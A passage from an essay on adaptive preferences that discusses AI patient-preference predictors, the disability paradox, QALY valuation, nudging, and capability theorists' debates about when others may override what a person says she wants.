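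Some critics of Rid and Wendler's idea wanted predictions based on the patient's own values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a version that tries to do this. They would take a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, and train it further on material that the patient wrote or that describes her. They have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. A language model's answer can depend on how politely someone words the question, and it would be alarming if a patient's treatment depended on that too.

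In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that such a system can't do much good in any case. If a patient once wrote to her sister that she never wanted to be on a ventilator, the family can read the letter. If she wrote nothing relevant, the system will produce a plausible answer based on what people in general want. I think this overlooks patients who leave many faint clues, such as how they talked about a dying uncle or why they changed doctors. A machine might combine hundreds of these clues better than a grieving family could, but researchers would have to test whether it does.

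The best evidence that it might comes from outside medicine. Earp and colleagues cite a study that used interviews to make a simulated copy of each participant, with a language model answering questions as that person would. They report that the copies predicted a wide range of people's attitudes and preferences with an accuracy of about 85 per cent. This is easy to misread as 85 right answers out of 100. The researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, and measured the copies against how consistent people were with themselves:

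score = (how often the copy matches the person) / (how often the person matches her own earlier answers).

If a woman repeats 80 per cent of her own answers when asked again, and a machine copy of her matches 68 per cent of her answers, the copy scores 85 per cent, which is 68 divided by 80. This adjustment makes sense because nobody should expect a machine to predict answers she gives more or less at random. But a family deciding about a ventilator needs to know the unadjusted figure of 68 per cent.

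Other tests replace real people with simulated ones. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes a trial of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 "synthetic patients" whose answers the researchers had generated from real cancer patients' choices. Even a perfect score would show only that GPT-4 can predict the synthetic patients' answers, and someone would still have to check how closely these patients resemble any particular woman with cancer.

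### What counts as the right answer?

People building these systems have to decide what the systems should predict. A BMJ blog post describes a group of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists who soon faced this choice when they tried to predict decisions about resuscitation. They could train the system on the instruction in each patient's file or on the instruction the patient would have wanted. Doctors need to know what the patient would have wanted, but that may not be recorded anywhere.

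Checking the prediction later is not much easier. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient may have left no record of her wishes, can't answer now, and may die as a result of the decision. If she recovers, illness may have changed what she wants. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that a researcher named Ahmad is preparing to test models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital that works with the University of Washington. He can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and confirms it. Survivors are an unusual group to ask, since many of them will be glad they were treated. Ahmad hopes that such models will eventually be right about two-thirds of the time, about as often as relatives are.

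Most researchers therefore ask healthy or conscious people what they would want if they had a particular illness. Earp and colleagues also suggest following people who are likely to lose the ability to decide soon, and comparing predictions with what they say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards. Both methods are reasonable for comparing judges, but in both, whatever the patient says counts as the right answer.

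The tests of relatives, choice architects and machines can't show whether an observer has correctly identified an adaptive preference, because they score him against what the person says or chooses. The speed-dating experiment has the same limit, since it scores predictions against what the participant says she felt. If an observer thinks that 100 women who say they are content with their wages really want something better, any test that uses their answers will mark him wrong 100 times, while someone who repeats what the women say will get a perfect score. The observer's score would be the same whether he was mistaken or had noticed something the women don't admit to themselves.

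So we can't conclude from low scores that nobody ever knows a person's wants better than she does, or from high scores that somebody does. A simulated copy that matched all of Clara's answers would reproduce what she says, including anything she says only because she has never imagined another kind of marriage.

### Testing a want that the person denies

A better test would score the judge against what a person chooses, and keeps choosing, once she has more options. Suppose a factory agrees to hire any of 200 women who work at brick kilns. Before they hear about it, a researcher describes the job to each woman in private, including the hours, the pay and the childcare, and asks whether she would want it. A judge, who could be a husband, an organiser or a language model, predicts what each woman will do. The researcher keeps the predictions sealed so that he can't talk anyone into proving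 him right. Then the factory makes the offer, and the kiln promises to take back anyone who changes her mind. Here are some invented results:

| The woman said | The judge predicted | Number of women | At the factory a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | 60 |
| no | no | 50 | 10 |
| no | yes | 50 | 35 |
| yes | no | 20 | 8 |

In this example, the judge was right about 147 of the 200 women, and the women were right about themselves in 123 cases. The third row shows 50 women who said they didn't want the job when the judge thought they did, and 35 of them took it and stayed. Another 50 women said no and the judge agreed with them, and only 10 of those were there a year later. A judge who predicted "yes" for all 200 would have been right about 113, so this one knew something about individual women and wasn't just assuming that everyone wants to work in a factory.

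It is less certain what he knew. He may have seen a wish that these women already had and denied, or he may have been good at guessing who would come to like factory work after a few months, as Salma would have come to like trading cloth. The researcher could learn something from how quickly the women accepted. If a woman who had said no takes the job on the first morning, the work hasn't had time to change her. She may only be curious, but curiosity is a weak explanation if she is still there a year later with her old job open to her. If another woman holds out for months and accepts only when her neighbours do, it is more likely that her wants changed along the way.

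A researcher repeating Jensen's experiment with recruiters in rural India could add most of this at little cost by asking the young women and their fathers for predictions before the recruiters arrived. The results would show whether fathers know things about their daughters' wants that the daughters would deny, or just assume that their daughters want what the fathers think proper, as the choice architects in Cologne might lead us to expect.

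Even a judge who predicted well would have earned trust only about the kind of choice he had predicted. An organiser who can tell which women will stay in a factory job may know little about marriage, and his predictions about marriage would be much harder to test. A researcher can arrange for a factory to offer jobs to 200 women, but she can't arrange for Clara to try an equal marriage for a year and be free to return to her old one if she prefers it.

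## Who knows better what life with an illness or disability is worth?

Outsiders' judgements about illness and disability are easier to test than their judgements about marriage. People fall ill or become disabled, and some recover, so researchers can ask people what such a life is like before, during and after it. The people living it often rate it much higher than healthy people expect. Health services use ratings like these to decide which treatments to pay for, so it matters a good deal whom they ask.

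### Better than it looks

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent called their quality of life good or excellent. The paradox is that most outsiders would think the same lives undesirable. Stroke survivors give similar answers. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites an earlier study by the same researchers in which over 70 per cent of survivors, most with some remaining disability, rated their health good or excellent.

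Outsiders can have very low expectations of life with a disability. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a list of findings compiled for the campaign group Not Dead Yet, cites a 1994 study of people paralysed in all four limbs by spinal injuries. Of these, 86 per cent rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of the emergency staff who treated such patients thought they would say the same if they had the same injury.

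These figures don't show that disability hardly matters. Nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's more seriously disabled respondents did not call their lives good, and *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* notes that the less happy respondents often mentioned pain and fatigue. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which some people's well-being declined for a long time after they became disabled. People who agree to a long interview may also be doing better than those who refuse.

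### Why do the answers differ?

Healthy people may imagine the condition badly. A man who pictures being paralysed thinks about stairs and catheters, and forgets that he would still watch football and quarrel with his brother. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* calls this the focusing illusion. *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005) suggests that healthy people think about the shock of falling ill and overlook how far they would get used to being ill.

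Even people who treat a condition can misjudge what it is like. After a colostomy, a patient's bowel empties through an opening in the belly into a bag. In *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems*, 156 surgeons, nurses and students picked the seven problems they thought troubled such patients most. They did better than chance at identifying six of the seven problems that mattered most according to patients' own answers. But almost 80 per cent chose how often the bag needs changing, which was not one of the seven.

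Patients may also have adapted, which can happen in very different ways. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, uses a list of these ways from the bioethicist Paul Menzel and his colleagues. It includes learning new skills, finding other activities and changing one's goals, but also denying the problem, losing sight of what full health is like and expecting less, which are closer to what the fox did. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may discover that she loves teaching, or she may tell herself that she never played very well. Either might raise her rating of her life by the same amount.

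Jølstad argues that even the less admirable kinds of adaptation do some good, because they reduce suffering. In one of his examples, a botched operation leaves a patient badly scarred. The patient gives up a busy working and social life, stays indoors playing video games, and after a while is happy and wants nothing else. Jølstad thinks this is better than staying indoors miserable, but he acknowledges that the loss of an active life may outweigh the happiness.

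If the pianist really has come to care more about teaching, she and her healthy friends can rate her life differently without either side being mistaken. Her friends are using their current values, while she is using values she acquired through a transformative experience.

Patients and healthy people may also mean different things by the same rating. *Residual Cognitive Capacities* cites evidence that people rate their health against others of about their own age, so an eighty-year-old's 7 out of 10 may describe worse health than a student's. It also cites evidence that people answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients. But the article concludes that these differences can't be the main reason for the gap.

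Changes in how people use a scale can also hide an improvement. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 patients with spinal cord injuries rated their health at three interviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the first interview, they expected their rating to rise by 0.16 by the last, but it rose by only 0.06. They may have adapted less than they expected, or they may have felt better but rated their health by a higher standard.

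*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the nerve disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, suggests that patients may answer questions about their quality of life by naming the good things they still experience. They may not be adding up the good and the bad, or comparing their lives now with their lives before the illness. If so, a patient who says her life is good isn't saying that she lost little to the illness.

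### Trading years for health

Health economists try to avoid the problem of scales by asking people to trade years of life for health. Suppose a woman would be equally happy to live ten years with a colostomy or eight years in full health. She values life with a colostomy at 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Someone who would not give up any time to be rid of the colostomy values life with it at 1.

Researchers used this method, the time trade-off, in *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*. Crohn's disease is an inflammation of the bowel that can open abnormal passages, called fistulas, near the anus. About 200 people with the disease and 221 members of the public valued the same four descriptions of it.

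| Condition described | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mild disease with active fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Severe disease with active fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Patients and the public agreed about mild disease, but patients thought severe disease less bad than the public did. Part of the gap comes from people who would not give up any of their remaining life for full health. For severe disease without fistulas, 30 per cent of patients refused, compared with 10 per cent of the public. These patients may have found the disease bearable, or they may have been more attached to the years they had left.

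Patients don't always give higher ratings. Jølstad cites research in which people with depression valued their own health lower than the public did. Chronic pain is also hard to get used to. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thinks this is because people normally stop paying attention to a situation that doesn't change, but pain and depression keep drawing their attention.

### The people who got better

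If current patients are right because they have experienced the condition, former patients should agree with them. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, so that their bowels worked normally again. In a time trade-off, former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. A review of bowel cancer studies, *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, lists a difference in utility of 0.20 between current and former patients.

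Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients assumed a colostomy must have made life bad and filled in the past to match, rather than remembering how they had felt. People do this with other illnesses too. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered seven of ten aspects of their lives as worse than they had rated them at the time. Their average rating for managing work and everyday activities was 72 out of 100 at the time, but 41 in retrospect. This supports the explanation only partly, because they remembered their overall quality of life about as they had rated it. Patients in *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* also tended to remember their symptoms before surgery as worse than they had reported.

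The former colostomy patients could also have been right about their past. A person who expects doctors to reverse her colostomy has less reason to get used to it. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues predicted that people with an irreversible colostomy would become happier than those with a reversible one, and followed both groups for six months after the operation. The subtitle gives the result as "Adaptation to a Permanent, But Not to a Temporary, Disability". If many of the former patients in the 2006 survey had been waiting for a reversal, they may have been miserable while they had the colostomy and remembered it correctly.

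To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask patients to value life with a colostomy while they have one, then ask them again after the reversal. If a woman rates that life at 0.8 while she has the bag and 0.6 afterward, they could ask her what she said the first time. If she thinks she said 0.6, her memory has changed. But she might remember saying 0.8 and still disagree with it. Now that she can swim and sleep without worrying about leaks, she may be willing to give up more years to keep that freedom. In that case, she and her earlier self disagree about the value of a life they both know well, and better information won't settle it.

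### Whose happiness do we doubt?

Suppose a blind woman says that she likes her life and has no wish to see, and a critic replies that she has merely adapted to blindness. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to this kind of reply, particularly to Nussbaum's version of the capability approach. On Nussbaum's view, a preference is suspect if a person has come to want something worse because her options were limited. The critic can therefore dismiss the blind woman's testimony only by assuming that being blind is worse. But they disagree about that very assumption, and her testimony was supposed to be evidence about whether it is true.

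The same reasoning would discredit many other people. Consider a gay man in a town where most people dislike homosexuality. His life is harder than his straight brother's and he has fewer potential partners, but he says he wouldn't want to be straight. Few people who respect him would call this a coping mechanism. Barnes thinks we should treat the blind woman's preference the same way. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*, Barnes holds that a physical disability is neutral for a person's overall well-being and does not in itself make anyone worse off.

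Barnes still wants to distrust a kidnap victim's attachment to her captor. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), by Jessica Begon, Barnes separates facts about a person, such as her sex, sexuality or disability, from wrongs that other people do to her. This lets Barnes trust a preference for being disabled but not one for being a captive. Begon finds this distinction misleading, because much of what makes deafness or blindness disabling is the way other people arrange schools, jobs and buildings. Chronic pain, on the other hand, is a fact about a person's body and would remain bad however well others treated her.

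A critic could also try to avoid the circle by giving a separate reason to think that blindness is worse. Most of the gay man's difficulties would disappear if his neighbours became more tolerant, but the blind woman still couldn't see a car coming, even in the most considerate city. This difference is real, but sighted people have limitations too, and we would have to ask people who live with a particular limitation to find out whether it spoils a life.

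The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu also object that Barnes can't properly explain why it is wrong to cause a disability. If being blind is no worse than being sighted, blinding someone may seem to do her no harm. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says they have misunderstood what her view commits her to. A defender of her view can at least say that nobody may alter another person's body so drastically without consent. Being blinded is also frightening and difficult, even if the person has a good life ten years later.

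Barnes's argument works against anyone whose only reason for doubting the blind woman is that she is blind, but it doesn't show that she is right about everything she might say. She can tell us from experience that her life is good. If she has been blind from birth and says her life is as good as it would have been with sight, she is comparing it with a life she has never had. A sighted person who says that blindness would be worse is also guessing about one of the two lives. Jølstad reports a similar point by the health economists Matthijs Versteegh and Werner Brouwer: the public don't know what an illness is like, but patients don't currently experience full health either.

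We can also accept that she has adapted without holding it against her, just as nobody holds it against Dorsey's diabetic that she came to prefer nuts to cake.

### Satisfied and still owed something

Some people's satisfaction seems a bad basis for policy. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* retells Sen's example of a 1944 survey taken after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were more malnourished and in worse health. An official who used these answers to decide where to send doctors would have sent nearly all of them to the men.

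Begon does not conclude that the widows were irrational. A widow might put her children's meals before her own because she loves them, or because they will look after her when she is old. If food is short whatever she does, her preference could be a good guide to her interests, but it is still a bad guide to what others owe her. Begon calls such a preference "justice adaptive". The fox's preference is only "well-being adaptive", because he would be better off wanting and getting the grapes, but nobody owes him any.

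In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon considers a disabled student who decides against university because the universities she could attend treat disabled people badly. Her choice is sensible, and she would prefer a university that welcomed her. Another student, who has come to believe that university isn't for people like him, may have no such preference, and his view may fit with everything else he believes. Begon thinks neither student is irrational, but a government can't use either decision to show that it need not make universities accessible.

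Officials still need to know which satisfied people to overrule. Begon's test is whether a person had the central opportunities in life when they formed the preference, regardless of what they now think of those opportunities. Begon doesn't count hearing as one of them, because deaf people can learn, work, make friends and use their other senses if the people around them accommodate them. So she trusts a deaf person's preference for being deaf, but not his preference for staying out of work if he formed it when no employer would hire him.

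This protects disabled people from the charge of irrationality, but an outsider still has to decide that work is central and hearing isn't. Begon accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if a society removed every disadvantage it attaches to deafness, deaf people would have no claim on it for a cure. She expects many deaf people to welcome this and many others to object. A man who went deaf at fifty and misses his daughter's voice would probably object.

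### When the ratings decide who gets treated

Many health services compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as u, the value people give it. Curing the illness for t years gains t × (1 − u) QALYs, and keeping someone alive with it for t years gains t × u. Suppose the public values life with some condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8.

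| Treatment | Healthy years gained, by the public's value | Healthy years gained, by patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition for ten years | 4 | 2 |
| Adds ten years of life with the condition | 6 | 8 |

Now suppose the cure costs £100,000, the life-extending treatment costs £200,000, and the health service pays up to £30,000 for each healthy year. Using the public's value, a healthy year costs £25,000 from the cure and about £33,000 from the life-extending treatment, so the service funds only the cure. Using the patients' value, a healthy year costs £50,000 from the cure and £25,000 from the life-extending treatment, so the service funds only the life-extending treatment. The patients' higher rating of their own lives therefore strengthens the case for keeping them alive but weakens the case for curing them, while the public's lower rating has the opposite effect. Writers on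 disability discrimination call this the QALY trap.

Using the public's value for cures and the patients' value for extending life can overstate the benefit of treatment, even though it might seem the kindest approach. Suppose doctors save a woman who has the condition and also cure her, giving her ten years in full health. This method counts 8 healthy years for saving her life, using the patients' value, and 4 for curing her, using the public's, which makes 12 in total. Counting the two years that don't exist would take resources from other patients.

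*Disability, discrimination and death* considers a hospital that can't treat every newborn who needs life-saving care. One baby would grow up able to walk and another would need a wheelchair. The article accepts that both lives would be worth living, and asks whether the hospital may still prefer the first baby because it is generally better to be able to walk. Critics of such a policy cite the disability paradox, including evidence that children with cerebral palsy are far more satisfied with their lives than others expect.

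Most assessment bodies that use QALYs rely on the public's values. Under the 2022 manual of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, patients describe their own health on a questionnaire covering areas including pain and mobility, and analysts score the answers with values from the general public. Sweden's pricing agency, TLV, instead prefers values from people who have the condition, according to its 2017 guidelines.

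One can argue for asking the public because they pay for the service, any of them may need it, and they haven't adapted to the illness. The researchers behind ASCOT, a British questionnaire about social care, weighted its answers by the preferences of 1,000 members of the public, partly to guard against adaptive preferences (van Loon, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2017, *Quality of life in a broader perspective*). But people who used the services had much the same preferences as everyone else, so the choice of whom to ask made little difference in this case.

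Public values also have a weakness. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that when people who can see say how many years they would give up to avoid blindness, "we are measuring fear". Dolan notes in *Thinking about it* that people would often give up a lot of life to avoid conditions that patients seem largely to get used to. A health service that relies on the public's answers may spend too much on conditions that healthy people fear and too little on depression, which is worse than they imagine.

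Jølstad wants health services to consider how easily people in general adapt to each illness, but not how well a particular patient has coped. That way, a patient who has worked hard to make the best of things wouldn't lose priority to one who hasn't. He suggests combining patients' ratings of their own experience with measures of what they can and can't do. Accounting for adaptation would matter especially in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which give priority to severe illness, and in England, where NICE has added a similar rule. If these countries overlook it, they will rank chronic pain too low compared with conditions that people get used to.

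The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research body that assesses drug prices, has reported another measure alongside QALYs since 2018. It counts every added year of life equally, whatever condition the person is in. Ten more years for a paralysed woman would count as much as ten more years for anyone else, regardless of who had rated her life. But analysts still need a rating to decide how much it is worth spending to relieve her condition, and it has to come from her or from people who have never been paralysed.

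## When may others act against what a person says she wants?

A health service has to use somebody's ratings, because it has money to spend and can't treat everyone, but a relative or a charity can often leave a person alone. Anyone who wants to act against what she says therefore needs a reason to act, as well as a reason to think she is wrong about herself.

Knowing what a person really wants doesn't give anyone the authority to decide for her. A friend may know better than you which flat you would be happy in, but she has no right to sign the lease in your name. Permission to override a person would also be used by people who are mistaken about her. If relatives may use force whenever they are sure, Salma's uncle may march her to the teachers' college and her grandmother may lock her in the house. Limiting the permission to relatives who are right wouldn't solve this, because the mistaken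 ones would think it applied to them too.

### What could a labour organiser do?

An organiser thinks the women at a brick kiln would really rather work in a factory. He could respond in several ways, and the consequences of misjudging one of the women depend on which he chooses.

| What he does | What happens to a woman who really prefers the kiln |
|---|---|
| Persuades the factory to hire women | She stays at the kiln |
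| Tells the women about the factory's hours and pay | She listens and stays at the kiln |
| Puts every woman on the factory's list unless she objects | She may end up in the factory because she was too shy to object |
| Gets the kiln to stop hiring women | She loses the job she preferred |

Getting women barred from the kiln for their own good is plainly paternalistic. Adding a job or giving them information is not, unless he misleads them. The automatic list is a nudge, which changes how options are presented without removing any. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are paternalistic.

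Paternalism is easier to defend when it stops a choice that someone makes through ignorance or compulsion. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides the choice of a competent person who knows what she is doing. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the man knows that the bridge is risky and wants to cross anyway, Mill thinks others should leave the decision to him.

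Suppose the kiln owner lends money to workers who agree to stay until they have repaid it. If a woman can't read the contract, the organiser may stop her from signing and explain it to her. If she understands it and wants to sign because her son needs medicine tonight, stopping her is hard paternalism and leaves her son without medicine.

Adapted preferences don't fit easily into this scheme. Overriding one would count as soft if it were a sort of ignorance, like Vasanti's not knowing that her family would take her in, which her relatives could correct by telling her. But a woman who knows all about the factory and no longer cares for paid work isn't mistaken about any fact. The organiser can tell her how he thinks she came to feel that way, but if she dismisses his explanation and goes home, he has no soft measures left.

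### Can an extra option do harm?

Some bioethicists are more worried about artificial wombs than about a job offer, which seems harmless because anyone can turn it down. They fear that if artificial wombs became safer for the baby than pregnancy, people would start to think a woman selfish for wanting to be pregnant. Nobody can yet grow a baby outside the body from conception to birth, but in 2017 a team in Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in a device called a biobag.

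Zhou (2025), in *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument*, replies that one could raise this objection to almost any social change. When more women go to university, women who would rather keep house may feel pressure too, but few people think that is a reason not to educate women. Zhou also argues that some critics are inconsistent, because they accept that a woman can autonomously choose a risky womb transplant even if she wants it partly because her society prizes pregnancy. On Zhou's view, they should say the same of a woman who chooses an artificial womb partly because her society prizes safety.

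That is a good reply to anyone who would withhold an option because of the pressure it might bring, but the pressure could still be real. Once a school opens, a mother who keeps her daughter at home has to explain why, which she didn't have to do when there was no school.

Zhou asks why women might prefer pregnancy even to a safer alternative. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it harms the person and she formed it in response to injustice. Zhou sees nothing suspect in wanting the closeness of carrying a child, or in wanting the experience for its own sake, as a climber might want to climb a hard mountain. But she is suspicious of the preference when a woman has few other ways to earn respect, or when people punish her for having no children. She cites research from Nigeria that found infertile women often faced abuse, divorce and neglect in old age.

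One woman can have all these reasons at once and not know how much each of them counts. A Nigerian wife who gets pregnant to avoid being thrown out may simply be making the best of her situation. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that choices like hers, or like that of the mother who marries off a daughter she can't feed, are not adaptive preferences. They call for different remedies than adaptive preferences do, and treating the two alike risks "testimonial injustice", giving someone's word less credit than it deserves.

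Zhou's main practical proposals don't require anyone to sort these women into types. She opposes interfering with anyone's choice of pregnancy, and wants societies to give women more options and tackle the injustices behind some of their choices. More controversially, she doesn't think governments should treat women's present views as decisive. *The path toward ectogenesis* describes a survey in which members of the public found artificial wombs much more acceptable for saving extremely premature babies than for sparing women the burdens of pregnancy. Zhou could say that people have learnt to see those burdens as normal, but they may also be wary of a machine that doesn't exist, which is sensible whatever their society has taught them.

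### Who decides what to offer?

A government can't offer everything, so somebody has to decide which opportunities matter most. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum doesn't want to base that decision on existing preferences, because for much of history many people have preferred not to let women have the opportunities on her list, or not on equal terms with men. She would have governments secure those opportunities for everyone and leave adults free not to use them. A person with time to play may work every weekend, and a person with plenty of food may fast, which is very different from starving.

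Children are an exception. Nussbaum accepts compulsory schooling because a girl who never learns to read can't choose as an adult whether to read. She also allows some pressure on adults where health and safety are at stake, within limits that respect their liberty.

The philosopher Alison Jaggar asks who writes the list, and who decides whose objections to it count. Nussbaum says she revised her list after talking to people in several countries, including poor women in India. But if women's agreement counts as support for the list, while their disagreement may be attributed to having adapted to deprivation, no answer could count against it. Barnes makes a similar complaint about critics who dismiss a blind woman's testimony. Jaggar also thinks Western philosophers who dwell on how other cultures treat women tend to overlook what rich countries do to keep those women poor.

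Nussbaum could answer that everyone who criticises an arrangement relies on some idea of what people need, and that a written list at least lets others dispute that idea. That answer is fair, as long as she would remove an item from the list when women who have tried it still don't want it.

Sen refuses to draw up a fixed list of capabilities. He thinks people should decide which ones matter, and how much, through public discussion in which they hear how others live and have to defend their own views. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* notes that Sunstein also looks to democratic deliberation to deal with adaptation. If philosophers instead set stricter conditions on which desires count, they risk encouraging officials to override people's actual desires.

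Public discussion is weak here because, by Sen's own account, the people who have suffered most lack the courage to want much, and they probably won't speak up at a village meeting in front of the landlord. Organisers can meet women separately or hold a secret vote, but this helps a woman who has kept quiet about what she wants more than one who has stopped wanting it.

### Asking before acting

Khader advises an aid worker to talk to a woman who seems to prefer something that is bad for her, rather than correct her. The aid worker starts with only a vague idea of what a decent life requires, and the two of them work out what it means in this woman's case and what would have to change. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader recommends starting from the assumption that people generally want their own flourishing, so if a woman seems not to, the aid worker has probably missed something.

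An observer who judges what a woman really wants may make one of the mistakes Khader warns against. One is blaming a woman's attitudes for a lack of options, which Khader calls "psychologizing the structural". In her example of an imposed trade-off, a woman risks catching HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, and she depends on him for money and physical safety. Someone who mistakes this for a lack of self-respect might send her on a confidence course, when she needs an income of her own and somewhere safe to go. Another mistake is "confusing difference with deprivation", as when a visitor pities a woman for living with her mother-in-law without asking whether she likes it.

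Khader also objects to treating one bad preference as a sign that all of a person's preferences are bad. People who put themselves last usually do so only in some parts of their lives. A woman may serve herself the smallest portion at home but bargain hard in the market, and an aid worker who notices the bargaining can build on her willingness to pursue her own interests there.

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's approach, but argues that writers on development use "adaptive preference" for several different states of mind, and that how practitioners should intervene depends on which one a person has. For example, a woman who thinks girls can't learn mathematics needs to see a girl doing it, but that won't help a woman who knows girls can learn it and doesn't care whether they do.

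The conversation may also go wrong. A woman who wants money from an aid worker's budget has a reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Or she may speak honestly and still prefer something that harms her. Khader admits that such people are the hard cases for her view. When a preference is a reasonable response to bad conditions, Khader would change the conditions rather than the preference. That works for the wife who risks HIV, but not for someone who would choose the same thing in much better conditions.

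### Better off as judged by themselves

Many bad choices are mistakes rather than expressions of conviction, and Thaler and Sunstein think an outsider can often act in these cases without the long conversation. They recommend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves", such as enrolling workers in a savings plan unless they opt out, or keeping cigarettes out of sight in a shop. Fabian and Pykett (2021), in *Be Happy*, explain that the standard is what a person would prefer on cool reflection. A shopkeeper who hides the cigarettes is only removing a temptation for a smoker who wants to quit.

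This standard gives others little justification for correcting adaptive preferences. If Clara, after thinking calmly about it, wants her husband to handle the money, Thaler and Sunstein have no grounds for nudging her towards her own bank account. She might come to like having one, but she might have been just as pleased without it.

Nudging has critics even when it targets ordinary slips, and Fabian and Pykett collect their objections. A dieter who learns to avoid the sweets aisle discovers something about herself that she wouldn't if someone had rearranged the shop for her. Officials may pass off their own preferences as the public's, or blame people's habits for problems that come from poverty or bad public transport. Only 62 per cent of the nudges in one large analysis had statistically significant effects. Some researchers prefer "boosts", which teach people to notice and manage their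 own biases.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners lack the knowledge to nudge well. They adapt Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, that no planner can gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances. For example, an official might think that poor women spend money too quickly and want to hold back part of their benefits until later in the month. He would have to know how much of her spending each woman would call a mistake, and what she already does about it. One woman might overspend by 10 coins if she didn't give 10 coins to a savings club every payday. If the official holds back another 10, he corrects a mistake she has already corrected, and she may not be able to buy medicine. Her neighbour may have a different weakness and not belong to a savings club.

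People who lack this kind of knowledge tend to rely on their own tastes instead, as the choice architects in Cologne did. Still, Rizzo and Whitman's argument can't rule out all influence, because the official has to pay the benefit on some day, and any day will suit some women's habits better than others'. He could let each woman choose her own payday, which takes less knowledge than choosing for her.

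Economists who want to avoid paternalism can't simply defer to preferences that shift with the situation (Thoma 2020). Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, would stop trying to find out what people really prefer and instead judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they might want. A woman who takes the cake on Monday and the apple on Tuesday has used her opportunities both times, and she doesn't need to justify the change.

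This has an unexpected advantage when people have adapted. Since Sugden counts opportunities for what a woman *might* want, she still loses out if nobody will hire her, even if she has stopped wanting a job. Nussbaum would say something similar. But Sugden relies mainly on markets to provide opportunities, and a market offers little to someone with no money. He also gives schooling no more importance than anything else people might want to buy.

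### What contentment doesn't settle

Suppose Jayamma is perfectly content and will stay so. The kiln still pays her less than the men for heavier work, and if that is unfair, the unfairness doesn't depend on how she feels about it.

In *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, Davies (2023) considers when a person has enough for her claims on others to end or weaken. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks she has enough when she is content, meaning she has no active interest in getting more, even if she knows more would be better. Huseby adds that she must be content for good reason, which rules out people who are content because others have manipulated them. Davies agrees that contentment matters but thinks people need enough of other things too, so a woman may be as satisfied as justice requires and still have too little control over her life.

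Davies also thinks it is especially urgent to help people who find their lives intolerable. If two families are equally poor and only one finds it crushing, he thinks that family has the stronger claim to help. This seems right for two such families, but as a general policy it could favour people who haven't adapted over people who have. The Bengal widows who made light of their bad health might again have been given lower priority than the widowers. Davies can say that the widows had other claims, such as a claim to food, that didn't depend on how they felt. But he admits that he has no good answer about which claims should take priority when they conflict.

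The kiln owner must offer Jayamma a fair wage, but no one may force her to take it, and she may give it to her brother if she likes. The owner can't keep the money just because she seems happy without it. Other women have an interest in this too, since an owner who can point to one contented worker will find it easier to underpay the rest.

### Cash or a girls' school?

Suppose a charity has $60,000 to spend on a village of 200 families. It can give each family $300, or open a secondary school for girls and run it for a few years. The parents ask for cash, and nobody has mentioned a school.

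If the charity builds the school anyway, it isn't forcing anyone to use it, and the parents are no poorer than before. The decision may still be condescending if the charity withholds the cash because it thinks the parents would waste it. But the school is mainly for the girls, and the parents are speaking for them much as relatives speak for a patient. A charity that puts a daughter's interests ahead of her father's wishes isn't overriding his judgement about his own life.

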